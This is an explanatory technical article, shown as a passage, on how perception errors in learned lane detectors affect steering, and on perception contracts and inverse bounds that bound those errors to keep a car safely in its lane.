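# Correcting perception errors at runtime in learned driving systems

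## How a perception error reaches the steering wheel

Lane keeping is a driver-assistance function that steers a car along the middle of its lane. In camera-based systems, a perception module, meaning the sensors and the software that interprets their signals, first turns each camera image into a few numbers, such as the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between the car and the road. A controller then computes steering, throttle and brake from those numbers. The controller is mostly old, well-understood engineering, but the perception module usually contains a neural network, and nobody has specified how wrong its output can be. Luca Carlone, a roboticist at MIT, says in Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the controller makes decisions based on perception results, and "there's no guarantee that those results are correct."

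Runtime correction compensates for the network's errors instead of improving the network itself. Engineers measure how far the network's output differs from the truth, use the measurements to bound where the car could really be, and have the car act on that bound as it drives. Quanta Magazine compares this to driving with a bad speedometer. A driver who knows that the needle is never off by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping it 5 mph below the limit.

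### The loop

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole system in one line:

$$x(t+1) = f(x(t),\ g(h(x(t), e)))$$

The brackets read from the inside out.

- $x(t)$ is the true state at time step $t$: the actual position, heading and speed of the car and of the vehicles around it.
- $e$ is the environment condition, which covers anything outside the true state that alters what the perception module outputs. Fog, low sun and worn lane markings all belong here.
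- $h$ is the perception module. It takes in the scene that $x$ and $e$ jointly produce and outputs a reading, for example "0.4 m left of the lane centre".
- $g$ is the controller, which turns the reading into steering, throttle and brake.
- $f$ is the car's dynamics. Given the present state and the commands, it yields the state one step later, and the loop starts again.

The true state appears twice in the formula, once inside $f$ and once inside $h$. The controller $g$ receives only the reading from $h$. If the car is 0.4 m off centre and $h$ outputs 0.1 m, then $g$, working correctly, computes the command that would suit a car 0.1 m off centre, and $f$ applies that command to the car that is 0.4 m off.

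The environment condition appears only in $h$, so in this model weather affects the car's motion only through the reading. (Rain that makes the road slippery would have to go into $f$.) A wrong command also moves the car, which changes the camera's view, and the next error depends on that view. A network's average error on a fixed set of photographs therefore isn't enough to predict how a car steered by it will behave.

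Engineers can inspect two of the three functions, writing $f$ down from textbook mechanics and reading $g$ as source code. The third, the perception module, is harder to inspect. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a lane-keeping system in which a network called LaneNet takes a colour image of 512 by 256 pixels. Two 18-layer sub-networks pick out the pixels that belong to lane markings and sort them into separate lines. Further code fits a curve to each line, warps the result into a bird's-eye view and calculates the reading from that view. No formula defines which pixel patterns count as a lane, so there is no specification to check the network against. LaneNet is also far too large for current verification tools.

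The usual approach is to treat the perception module as a black box, which means engineers run it and record its outputs without inspecting or changing its internals. For example, the method in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) needs only a data set that pairs the module's estimates with the true values.

### A small electric car on a straight road

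The running example from here on is the system that Hsieh and colleagues studied, which is simple enough to work through by hand. It is a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle, driving on a straight road at a constant speed of about 10 km/h, with steering as the only command.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | $W$ | 4.0 m |
| Speed | $v$ | 2.8 m/s |
| Time step | $\Delta T$ | 0.1 s |
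| Wheelbase | $L$ | 1.75 m |
| Controller gain | $K$ | 0.45 |
| Steering limit | $\delta_{max}$ | 0.61 rad (35°) |

The bicycle model represents the car's dynamics. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and it assumes that the tyres roll without slipping (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). The wheelbase is the distance between the front and rear axles.

The reading consists of two numbers. The cross-track error $d$ is the car's sideways distance from the lane centre, here positive when the car is to the right. The heading error $\psi$ is the angle by which the car would have to turn left to run parallel to the lane. The controller combines them in the Stanley rule:

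$$\delta = \psi + \arctan\left(\frac{K d}{v}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the steering angle, positive to the left, which the controller limits to 0.61 rad in either direction. The $\psi$ term lines the wheels up with the road. The arctan term turns them further, towards the centre line, by an angle that grows with distance from the line and shrinks with speed. The rule is named after Stanley, the Stanford University driverless car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge (*Proximally Optimal Predictive Control Algorithm for Path Tracking of Self-Driving Cars*, 2021).

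Rewritten relative to the lane, the equations of motion in Hsieh and colleagues become:

$$d(t+1) = d(t) - v\,\Delta T \sin(\delta - \psi)$$

$$\psi(t+1) = \psi(t) - \frac{v\,\Delta T}{L}\sin\delta$$

Suppose the readings are correct and the car is parallel to the lane, half a metre to the right of centre. The arctan term is 0.08 rad, or 4.6°, and in one step the car moves 2.2 cm back towards the centre. More generally, substituting the Stanley rule into the first equation cancels $\psi$ and, for small offsets, leaves approximately $d(t+1) = (1 - K\Delta T)\,d(t) = 0.955\,d(t)$. Each step removes 4.5% of the offset, and after five seconds about a tenth remains. Even at the edge of the lane the arctan term is only 0.31 rad, so the steering limit takes effect only if the car is also pointing well away from the lane's direction.

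### What a constant bias does

Now let the perception module add a fixed amount $b$ to every cross-track reading, while the heading reading stays correct. The controller receives $m = d + b$ in place of $d$, and the first equation of motion becomes

$$d(t+1) = d(t) - v\,\Delta T \sin\left(\arctan\left(\frac{K\,m(t)}{v}\right)\right)$$

Adding $b$ to both sides gives

$$m(t+1) = m(t) - v\,\Delta T \sin\left(\arctan\left(\frac{K\,m(t)}{v}\right)\right)$$

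This is the equation that $d$ obeyed when the readings were correct, with $m$ in place of $d$. The controller therefore drives the perceived error $m$ to zero instead of the real error $d$. When $m$ is zero, $d$ equals $-b$, so the car ends up parallel to the lane but off centre by the size of the bias, on the side opposite to the reading's error.

If the perception module reports that a centred car is 0.3 m to the right of centre, the controller steers left. Five seconds later the car is 0.27 m left of centre and still drifting towards 0.3 m. At 0.3 m the module reads zero, just as a correct module would for a centred car. The final offset depends on neither the gain nor the speed, so retuning the controller changes only how quickly the car reaches it.

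A constant bias in the heading reading also pushes the car sideways, but by an amount that depends on the tuning. If the module adds a fixed angle $c$ to $\psi$, the car settles where the arctan term cancels it, at $d = -(v/K)\tan c$. With the constants above, a heading bias of one degree shifts the car by 11 cm, and five degrees shifts it by 54 cm.

Brief errors are much less serious. If a single reading is wrong by half a metre and the next is right, the car moves about 2 cm and turns by less than a degree, and the following steps undo it. Hsieh and colleagues give the closed loop's ability to tolerate an occasional misclassification as a reason to analyse the whole loop rather than the network alone. Errors that persist in one direction are a greater concern, and LaneNet makes them. The same researchers ran 50 three-second simulations from starting points 0.6 to 0.9 m off centre, and the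 tracking error with LaneNet was biased compared with runs on perfect readings.

### Unsafe states and invariant sets

To judge whether an error is dangerous, we need to define the unsafe set, which contains every unacceptable state. For the example car, these are the states with $|d| > 2.0$ m, where 2.0 m is half the lane width. Because $d$ is measured from the centre of the front axle, this definition doesn't account for the width of the car. A car 1.5 m wide would begin to cross the line at $|d| = 1.25$ m.

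A car can be outside the unsafe set and already be unable to avoid entering it. For example, a car 1.95 m right of centre and pointing 50° away from the lane is not yet in the unsafe set. But its wheels turn at most 35°, so even with full left steering the front axle still moves outward at 15°, and one step later it is 2.02 m from the centre, which is in the unsafe set.

An invariant set is a set of safe states that the car never leaves if the controller acts on correct information. To prove that a set is invariant, it is enough to show that every state in it leads to another state in it, because the car then stays inside for a drive of any length. In one version of their analysis, Hsieh and colleagues use the set of states where $\sqrt{d^2 + \psi^2}$ is at most 1.27, where $d$ is the car's distance from the centre in metres and $\psi$ is its angle from straight in radians. Their simulated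 car always starts inside this set, since it starts within 1.2 m of the centre and within 15° of straight.

The proof depends on correct information. Miao and colleagues assume that an ideal perception module, $h^*$, and a controller together keep the car in the invariant set. The proof no longer applies when the real module, $h$, replaces the ideal one. The car may still stay in the set, because many wrong readings produce a command that keeps it there. Engineers need a description of the errors the real module makes so that they can compare them with the errors the loop can tolerate.

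### The two directions of a bound

Suppose, then, that they have run the black box many thousands of times in places where they knew the true state. They can organise the records in either of two ways. Going from true state to reading, they get a map $M$ that assigns to each state $x$ the set $M(x)$ of readings that the module may output there. A perception contract is a map of this kind whose readings, in addition, all keep the car in the invariant set. Going from reading to true state, they get an inverse bound, which assigns to each reading $y$ the set of states that could have produced it:

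$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}$$

The range of readings a true position can produce may look the same as the range of true positions a reading could come from, but a lopsided error shows the difference. If a module always places the car between 0 and 0.3 m too far to the right, a car that is truly 0.4 m right of centre produces a reading between 0.4 and 0.7 m. When the reading is 0.4 m, the car is truly between 0.1 and 0.4 m right of centre. Another module might be perfect except that it outputs zero whenever it finds no lane markings. Each true position can then produce only two readings, the correct one and zero. A reading of 0.4 m means the car is exactly 0.4 m right of centre, while a reading of zero is compatible with every position in the lane.

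The map from states to readings suits a proof carried out before the car drives. The proof takes each state $x$ in the invariant set and checks that every reading in $M(x)$ leads to an acceptable next state. On the road, the car cannot look up $M(x)$ because it does not know its true state. If it did, it would not need the perception module. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that checking a running system against their contracts requires special environments with enough extra sensors to measure the car's real position and heading.

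The inverse bound takes as input the module's reading, which the car always has. If the reading at the true state $x$ lies in $M(x)$, then by definition $x$ lies in the inverse bound for that reading, regardless of the fog. The controller still can't determine which state in the bound is the true one, but it can choose a command that takes all of them into account.

Building a controller around a measured perception error goes back at least to *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019), which treated a camera and a learned network together as a noisy "virtual sensor" with a bounded error. Perception contracts followed in 2022 and 2023 papers by Hsieh, Astorga and colleagues at the University of Illinois. Li, Ji and colleagues later generalised these contracts to find the environment conditions under which a vision-based landing system stays stable.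 Sun and colleagues reversed the bound in 2023 to land a quadcopter on a pad, and Miao and colleagues apply the reversed bound to a car keeping its lane behind another vehicle.

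## Why lane detectors fail when conditions change

A bound on the perception error has to hold in fog, at dusk and on worn roads, so it matters where the errors come from. A lane detector such as LaneNet turns a camera image into a reading in several steps, and each step uses only the output of the previous one, so an early mistake reaches the controller as a number that looks normal.

### From pixels to a reading

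One of LaneNet's two sub-networks labels every pixel as lane marking or background. It learned the difference from labelled images, in which a marking is usually a thin, pale stripe on darker asphalt. Fog reduces the contrast between paint and road, especially at a distance, where a line is already only a few pixels wide. At night, headlights illuminate only the nearest part of the lane, and worn markings are hard to detect in any light. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* that sun glare on a wet road can hide the markings from the camera completely.

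Stripes can also appear where there are no lane markings, even if nobody has tampered with the road. Zhang and colleagues list repaired strips of asphalt, tyre marks from hard braking, guard rails, and the long shadows of fences and streetlights under a low sun. Light passing between the bars of a railing can form bright lines on the road with nearly the same shape and colour as lane paint. Streetlight reflections are often white or yellow, like lane markings.

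The other sub-network gives each lane pixel a short list of numbers. Training makes these lists similar for pixels on the same line and different for pixels on different lines, and clustering code then groups pixels with similar lists into lines. A vehicle that hides part of a line can split it in two, and a shadow across two lines can join them. If the network misses a whole line, the clustering code cannot recover it, and the lanes on either side merge into one.

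A missing line distorts the cross-track error, which the module computes from the two boundaries of the lane. Let $l$ and $r$ be the sideways positions of the left and right boundaries, measured from the car and positive to the right. The cross-track error is then

$$d = -\frac{l + r}{2}$$

A centred car in a 4 m lane has $l = -2$ and $r = 2$, which gives $d = 0$. Suppose the example car is centred in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with lines at −6, −2, 2 and 6 m, and the detector misses the line at 2 m. The remaining lines look like a two-lane road with lanes 4 m and 8 m wide. The module pairs the line at −2 m with the one at 6 m and outputs $d = -2$, which places the car 2 m left of centre, so the controller steers right. A car 1.5 m wide begins to cross the missing line after a little over two seconds and about 6 m of driving. If the line stays missing, the car settles centred on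 it.

A lane-width check would catch a computed width of 8 m, because few lanes are that wide, but it would miss smaller errors. If a fence casts a shadow half a metre inside the right-hand marking, the module may mistake the shadow for the boundary. The computed lane is then 3.5 m wide, which is normal, but its centre is off by 0.25 m.

Curve fitting adds its own errors, mainly in the heading. The module gets the heading from the slope of the fitted curve, which is less accurate when less of the line is visible. If one end of the fitted line is 10 cm out of place, the slope is wrong by about 0.3° when 20 m of line is visible, but by 1.1° when fog cuts that to 5 m.

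The projection to a top-down view usually assumes a flat road and a camera fixed at a known height and angle. Under those assumptions, a point that appears at an angle $\alpha$ below the horizon lies at a distance

$$Z = \frac{H}{\tan \alpha}$$

where $H$ is the height of the camera. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, a point 10 m ahead appears 8.5° below the horizon. If the nose of the car dips by one degree under braking, the same point appears one degree higher in the image, and the formula places it 11.3 m away. Sideways distances grow in nearly the same proportion. A centred car still gets a reading of zero, since both boundaries move outward equally, but a car 1 m off centre gets a reading of about 1.13 m. A change of slope in the road ahead has a similar effect. If somebody knocks the camera one degree to the side, the heading reading is wrong by one degree in every frame until a mechanic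 recalibrates it.

### Why averaging does not remove the error

Engineers have long treated sensor errors as noise. The standard model is $y = x + w$, where $y$ is the reading, $x$ is the true value, and $w$ is a random error that averages zero and is independent from one reading to the next. If the typical size of $w$ is $\sigma$, the average of $n$ readings has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For example, averaging ten readings that each have a typical error of 30 cm reduces the error to about 9 cm.

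Lane detection errors break this model in several ways. They often have a preferred direction, as the biased LaneNet runs of Hsieh and colleagues illustrate, and averaging leaves a bias untouched. They also last as long as whatever causes them. At 10 km/h the example car spends seven seconds beside a 20 m fence and takes about 70 readings there, all of which may contain the same shadow. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of the average becomes

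$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If each reading has an error of 30 cm and the errors of any two readings have a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, averaging ten readings reduces the error only to about 27 cm, and averaging a thousand still leaves an error of about 27 cm.

The Kalman filter, the usual tool for combining readings over time, has the same problem. It blends each new reading with a prediction from the car's motion and computes an uncertainty for the result. In its basic form, that uncertainty depends on how much noise the engineer assumed, not on the readings, so it settles at the same small value whether the readings are right or all wrong in the same direction.

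The size of the error also varies with the true state. The dipping nose, for example, causes no cross-track error at the lane centre but 13 cm at 1 m from it. A single $\sigma$ measured on a well-centred car would be too small for a car near the edge, where there is least room for a mistake. This is one reason to describe the error as a function of position, as perception contracts do, rather than as one number for the whole road.

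A low confidence score from the network is a useful warning, but it doesn't accompany every bad reading. In simulated rain and fog, Miao and colleagues show a vehicle detector whose confidence drops for a nearby car. The same detector misses another car entirely, and a missed object has no score. For false lane lines, a high score doesn't show that the reading is right, because a pixel's score reflects its resemblance to the lane pixels in the training images, and a bright stripe under a railing may resemble them very closely.

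### How much accuracy the detectors lose

Zhang and colleagues give the most direct recent measurements for lane detectors. Their benchmark, LanEvil++, extends the 2024 benchmark LanEvil. It has 94 road scenes built in the driving simulator CARLA, with 14 kinds of misleading feature, each at five levels of severity. Simulation lets them render the same scene with and without a feature such as a tyre mark. Of the 50,292 test images, about 36,000 contain such a feature and the rest are clean counterparts. The 40,000 training images are all clean.

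The tested detectors use five approaches: labeling pixels, as LaneNet does; finding key points along each line; adjusting preset candidate lines; choosing the most likely lane position in each row of the image; and estimating the curve's coefficients directly. On average, they lost 5.27% in accuracy and 10.49% in F1 score. Accuracy is roughly the share of points along the true lines that the detector places correctly. F1 scores whole lines, combining the share of detected lines that are real with the share of real lines that the detector found. That would explain the larger drop in F1, since a partly wrong line can still count partially toward accuracy but not at all toward F1.

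Shadows did the most damage, cutting lane detection accuracy by up to 7.20%. Zhang and colleagues also tested driving systems built on vision-language models, which answer questions about a scene in words. Their answer quality fell by about 2%, but a score for written answers can't be compared with one for lane position. Retraining the lane detectors on hard examples improved robustness by 4.23%, but a retrained network still has no guaranteed limit on its error.

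LanEvil++ leaves out fog itself because its designers wanted features that mislead a detector rather than ones that degrade the whole image. According to *Lane Departure Accident Prevention in Foggy Conditions* (2025), the widely used lane benchmarks CULane, TuSimple and LLAMAS also contain no foggy images, and detectors that do well in good weather perform significantly worse in fog. The paper introduces a foggy data set, but it has only 1,423 images, compared with CULane's 130,000 or more.

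The closest evidence comparing different kinds of weather is on object detectors, which draw boxes around cars and pedestrians. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports how much their mAP50 drops relative to clear weather. This score counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Detector | Loss in rain | Loss in snow |
|---|---|---|
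| YOLOv8n | 29.38% | 23.53% |
| YOLO11m | 24.11% | 24.36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 19.15% | 16.05% |

Night was worse than either, with a loss of 52.76% for one of the models, while fog made little or no difference. The fog result seems to contradict the lane-detection paper, but the two tasks differ. A car is a large object with strong edges, while a lane marking 30 m away is a faint stripe a few pixels wide. The density of the fog in the test images also matters. A bound fitted for one task or one kind of fog could be badly wrong for another.

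### What the US road-safety agency has found

Benchmarks use still images or simulators. For real roads, the best public record of camera-based driver assistance failing in poor visibility comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Since October 2024, it has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone to perceive the road. To compensate for the cameras' limits, Tesla added a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for them and warn the driver.

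NHTSA closed the preliminary stage of its investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in March 2026. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

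These crashes involve vehicles ahead more than lane position, and nine crashes among some 2.4 million cars are not enough to calculate a failure rate. NHTSA believes it may not know of every case, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged. Still, the alleged defect is closely related to the problem with confidence scores, because perception got worse and the software meant to detect this did so too late or not at all.

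NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, its more detailed stage of investigation, and sent Tesla 24 requests in July. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers much of what an engineer would need to characterise the system from outside. The agency asks for the maximum distance at which FSD detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and the time it takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view. The agency also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how often the warning software raises false alarms or misses a real problem.

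False alarms give a manufacturer a reason to make warnings rarer or milder. The letter includes questions about what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, how much those changes increased missed detections, and why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another question is whether 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", are accurate.

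Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as under way and said it covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA calls the defect "alleged", and an engineering analysis does not mean the agency has found one.

### Why accuracy scores predict driving poorly

Accuracy and F1 measure how many points or lines a lane detector got right. They don't capture the direction of the errors, their order in time or the car's position when they occurred, so a high score doesn't show that the detector is safe to steer by.

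The order of the errors alone can make a tenfold difference to how far a car drifts. Suppose the example car takes 600 readings in a minute. Thirty are wrong by 1 m, all to the same side, and the other 95% are perfect. If the wrong readings come singly, one every two seconds, the controller mostly corrects for each one before the next, and the car never strays more than about 7 cm from the centre. If all 30 come in a row, the car is about 75 cm off centre three seconds later. A score that treats each frame separately would be the same in both cases.

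Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for the most extreme examples of this mismatch. They worked with object detection and not with lanes, and attacked the planner, the software that chooses the car's path from what perception reports. Their search looks for a sequence of perceived scenes $\hat{y}$ that scores as well as possible against the true scenes $y$ and still makes the car break a driving rule:

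$$\text{maximise } m(\hat{y}, y) \quad \text{such that} \quad r(\tau) < 0$$

Here $m$ is the perception score, $\tau$ is the resulting drive, and $r$ is a measure that is negative when the car breaks the rule, such as by colliding.

The search starts by deleting one vehicle at a time from everything the planner receives, to find the vehicles whose absence causes a crash. It then shortens the deletion by repeated halving until it is barely long enough to cause the crash. Finally, it restores more detections at random, with small errors in position and angle, and keeps each change that raises the score without preventing the crash. After tuning the system to cope with a real detector's typical errors, Sadeghi and colleagues ran the search against two planners in five CARLA scenarios, including turns across traffic and plain lane following. They found high-scoring errors that made both planners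 fail.

The experiment shows that a car can crash even when its lane detector scores well, but not how often this would happen by chance. The harmful errors were isolated in the space of possible inputs, so random testing could easily miss them. Their isolation also suggests that most slightly different errors would have done no harm.

Sadeghi and colleagues also tried a score that accounts for how long the detector misses a vehicle. Flickering detections do little harm, because the tracking software keeps a vehicle on record for one second after it was last detected. A continuous gap is worse, so the modified score subtracts a penalty for the longest unbroken stretch in which the detector misses a vehicle. This brings the score closer to measuring the quality of the information the planner receives, but the right penalty depends on the tracker and the planner, so it would have to be changed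 for a different car.

When Zhang and colleagues tested the driver-assistance software openpilot and the language-model-based system LMDrive in simulated scenes, misleading features led to wrong decisions and accidents, even though the average accuracy loss was only 5.27%. The accuracy score doesn't account for how far the car is from the edge of its lane, which way it is pointing or what the controller does with the reading, all of which affect whether an error is harmless.

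## Working out how much error the controller can absorb

The harm that a misreading does varies with the state of the car, so no single number can describe the tolerable error. A perception contract $M$ describes it state by state, through the set $M(x)$ of readings allowed at each true state $x$. Miao and colleagues define it by two conditions, which must hold for every state $x$ in the invariant set $R$ and every environment condition $e$ in a chosen range:

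- **Conformance:** $h(x, e) \in M(x)$. The module's reading lies inside the contract.
- **Correctness:** $f(x, g(y)) \in R$ for every $y \in M(x)$. Whichever allowed reading $y$ the controller receives, its command keeps the car in the invariant set.

Together the two conditions keep the car in $R$ at every step, because conformance ensures that the reading is inside $M(x)$, and correctness then ensures that the next state is in $R$.

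Either condition is easy to meet alone. If $M(x)$ contains every possible reading, the module always conforms, but some of those readings would make the controller steer the car off the road. If $M(x)$ contains only the perfect reading, the contract is correct, but no real module conforms to it. The difficulty is to find a set that includes the readings a real module produces but excludes any that would make the controller leave the road.

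### Proving one condition and testing the other

Correctness depends only on $f$, $g$ and $M$, and engineers have written down all three. For the example car, the claim involves four numbers: the true distance, the true heading, and the reading of each. A constraint solver can search for a combination in which the true state lies in the invariant set, the reading lies in the contract, and the next state lies outside the invariant set. If the solver establishes that no such combination exists, it has proved correctness for infinitely many states and readings.

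Conformance involves $h$, and therefore every image the camera could take. Proving it would require a formula for how position, weather and road surface determine the pixels, and nobody has one. Hsieh and colleagues write that "it does not make sense to prove anything mathematically" about the camera. In an earlier version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) point out that even after replacing the network with a contract, somebody still has to show that the contract covers the network, and they settle for statistical evidence that it does.

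According to *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), tools for verifying neural networks still focus on local robustness, the property that small changes to a given image don't change the output much. A proof of this for a photograph of a road taken at noon doesn't cover the same road at dusk.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses computer graphics to narrow the gap a little. It starts from a three-dimensional model of a scene, made of up to 750,000 coloured, partly transparent blobs, and computes the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over a continuous range of camera positions. These guaranteed bounds cover infinitely many images, but only of the modelled scene, and LaneNet would still be too large for the tools needed to check it against them.

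Engineers therefore test conformance by counting how many of the module's recorded readings fall within the contract. The safety claim is that the car stays in the invariant set as long as the readings stay within the contract.

### A tolerance worked out by hand

For the example car, a pocket calculator is enough to find part of a contract. Suppose the car is parallel to the lane and $d$ metres to the right of centre, and it must obey the rule "never move away from the centre". The distance reading is correct, but the heading reading is wrong by an angle $\varepsilon$. The Stanley rule then gives the steering angle

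$$\delta = \varepsilon + \arctan\left(\frac{K d}{v}\right)$$

and one step later the car is at $d - v\,\Delta T \sin\delta$. Its distance from the centre doesn't grow as long as the wheels don't point outwards, so $\delta$ must not be negative:

$$\varepsilon \geq -\arctan\left(\frac{K d}{v}\right)$$

A negative $\varepsilon$ means that the module reports a car as pointing towards the centre when it is parallel to the lane. The controller then steers outwards to correct the reported heading, which works against the arctan term. At 0.9 m, that term is $\arctan(0.45 \times 0.9 / 2.8)$, or 8.2°, and the misreading must not exceed it.

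If the heading is correct but the distance is wrong, the controller still steers towards the centre as long as the module places the car on the correct side of it. The table gives the largest tolerable error in each reading when the other is correct.

| True distance from centre | Heading misreading | Distance misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 8.2° | 0.9 m |
| 0.5 m | 4.6° | 0.5 m |
| 0.1 m | 0.9° | 0.1 m |
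| 0 m | none | none |

These limits apply to errors that steer the car away from the centre line. Errors in the opposite direction bring it back faster than intended, which is usually harmless. Even with the wheels fully turned, the car moves at most 16 cm sideways in one step, so it can end up farther from the line on the other side than it started only if it starts within 8 cm of the line.

### Why contracts break at the lane centre

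The tolerance falls to zero in the middle of the lane, even though a car there is in no danger. A car 0.9 m from the centre can easily absorb the 1.1° heading error from the earlier fog example. At 0.1 m, the same error exceeds the limit, and the car moves about 1 mm outwards. This movement is harmless, but it breaks the rule, so the contract can't include the reading.

A better network would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the rule "never move away from the centre" tolerates no error when the car is exactly at the centre. The rule is stricter than necessary because it makes every band around the centre line an invariant set, however narrow. One invariant band that fits inside the lane is enough to keep the car in it.

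Astorga and colleagues therefore relax the rule near the centre. They measure how far the car is from the ideal state by $V = \sqrt{d^2 + \psi^2}$. Their strict rule is that $V$ must never grow, which gives a car parallel to the lane the same limits on outward errors as in the table. The relaxed rule is

$$V(t+1) \leq \max(V(t),\ \rho)$$

With $\rho = 1$, $V$ may grow freely as long as it stays at or below 1, and above 1 the strict rule applies.

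When the example car is parallel to the lane and within 0.8 m of the centre, no single misreading can make it break the relaxed rule, because it can't move or turn far enough in one step. At 0.9 m, the relaxed rule raises the tolerable heading error from 8.2° to about 29°. A persistent error can still push the car outwards, but the tolerance tightens as $V$ approaches 1.

In exchange, the proof no longer guarantees that the car converges on the centre line, and the car may wander about a metre to either side. It still can't leave the lane, because the simulated cars start with $V$ no greater than 1.23, and the relaxed rule keeps $V$ from rising above the larger of its starting value and 1.

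### Fitting the largest safe ball

The hand calculation covers one heading and assumes that one of the two readings is correct. Hsieh and colleagues automated the calculation for every state in a region and for errors in both readings at once. Their method has three steps.

1. Divide the states into cells by distance and heading. The cells cover positions up to 1.2 m either side of the centre and headings up to 15° either side of straight.
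2. In each cell, fit the module's average reading by linear regression. If $y^*(x)$ is the correct reading at state $x$, the average is $A\,y^*(x) + b$. A camera that somebody has knocked to one side would show up in $b$, which is a constant offset. A dipping nose that stretches all sideways distances by 13% would show up in $A$.
3. Find the largest ball around that average that contains no unsafe reading. An optimiser searches all the states in the cell and all possible readings for the unsafe reading closest to the average:

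$$r^* = \min_{x,\,y}\ \lVert y - (A\,y^*(x) + b) \rVert \quad \text{such that } y \text{ breaks the rule at } x$$

The radius of the ball is slightly less than $r^*$, to allow for the optimiser's numerical error. If the optimiser proves that no reading is unsafe anywhere in the cell, the radius is infinite.

The method thus uses the data to choose the centre of each ball and the safety requirement to choose its size. The resulting contracts are correct by construction, whatever the module does. As a further check, Hsieh and colleagues ran CBMC, a program that looks for errors in C code, on the contract together with the controller's code. This check covers small differences between the mathematics and the software, such as the way the code computes an arctangent.

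They tried three grids, all with cells 0.3 m wide. They also compared a mixture of two-, four- and six-lane roads with two-lane roads alone.

| Grid | Cells | Height of a cell | Time, three road types | Time, one road type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 40 | 6° | 4.5 min | 6.1 min |
| 8 × 10 | 80 | 3° | 10.3 min | 12.8 min |
| 8 × 20 | 160 | 1.5° | 18.3 min | 22.5 min |

The conformance test used at least 300 images per cell and measured the share of readings inside the ball. On the finest grid, the ball contained more than 90% of LaneNet's readings in several cells. With 300 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 90% confidence that the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured share.

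Finer cells raised the share because a straight-line fit is more accurate over a smaller range of states, and because the radius has to suit the worst state in the cell. In the hand-worked example, a single cell from 0.1 to 0.9 m would have to use the 0.9° limit throughout. Testing only on two-lane roads also raised the share, since LaneNet's readings varied less and more of them fit inside a ball of the same size.

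Around the lane centre, coverage was close to zero on every grid. In some of these cells the radius was almost zero. In others, LaneNet's bias made its average reading unsafe, which left the contract empty. When Hsieh and colleagues replaced $V$ with other measures of error, the cells with poor coverage moved. With a rule about distance alone, for instance, they formed a band along the centre line at every heading. This is good evidence that the gap is caused by the rule rather than by a weakness of LaneNet in the middle of the lane. When the researchers required only that $V$ stay at or below 1.27, the gap at the centre disappeared. Coverage remained poor in the corners of the grid, where the car really is in danger because it is far from the centre and pointing away from it.

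The balls also approximate LaneNet's behaviour reasonably well. In the three-second simulations that revealed LaneNet's bias, the researchers steered the car using random readings drawn from the coarsest contract, and on average its true tracking error stayed close to the error with LaneNet. They then applied the method to a robot that drives between rows of corn, with a different network and different dynamics, and found the same pattern of good and bad cells.

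The example car takes ten readings a second, so at 90% coverage about one reading a second would fall outside the contract. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating coverage as the probability of a safe drive, because it depends on how they sampled the test images. A reading outside the ball may still be harmless, since the ball is usually much smaller than the set of safe readings.

In the hand-worked example, with the aligned car at 0.9 m and an unbiased module, the largest safe ball has a radius of about 0.14, because a heading error of 0.14 rad is already at the limit. The same radius applies to distance, so the ball admits distance errors of only 14 cm when the controller could absorb 90 cm. It also limits errors towards the centre as strictly as errors away from it. The method allows the ball to be stretched to admit larger distance errors, but a stretched ball is still symmetric,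 so it would still limit errors in both directions equally.

### Decision trees corrected by counterexamples

Astorga and colleagues replaced the balls with decision trees, which can describe lopsided sets. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. Here each test compares a number with a threshold, and the number is a sum or difference of the true values and the readings. The researchers required every contract to include all the harmless readings in the training data, and they built each one in a loop:

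1. A solver labels each pair of true value and reading as harmless or harmful, depending on whether the controller's response obeys the rule.
2. A learning algorithm builds a tree that separates the harmless pairs from the harmful ones without a single mistake.
3. The solver searches for a counterexample, meaning a pair that the tree accepts but that breaks the rule.
4. If the solver finds one, it joins the data as a harmful pair, and the algorithm builds a new tree. The loop ends when the solver finds no more.

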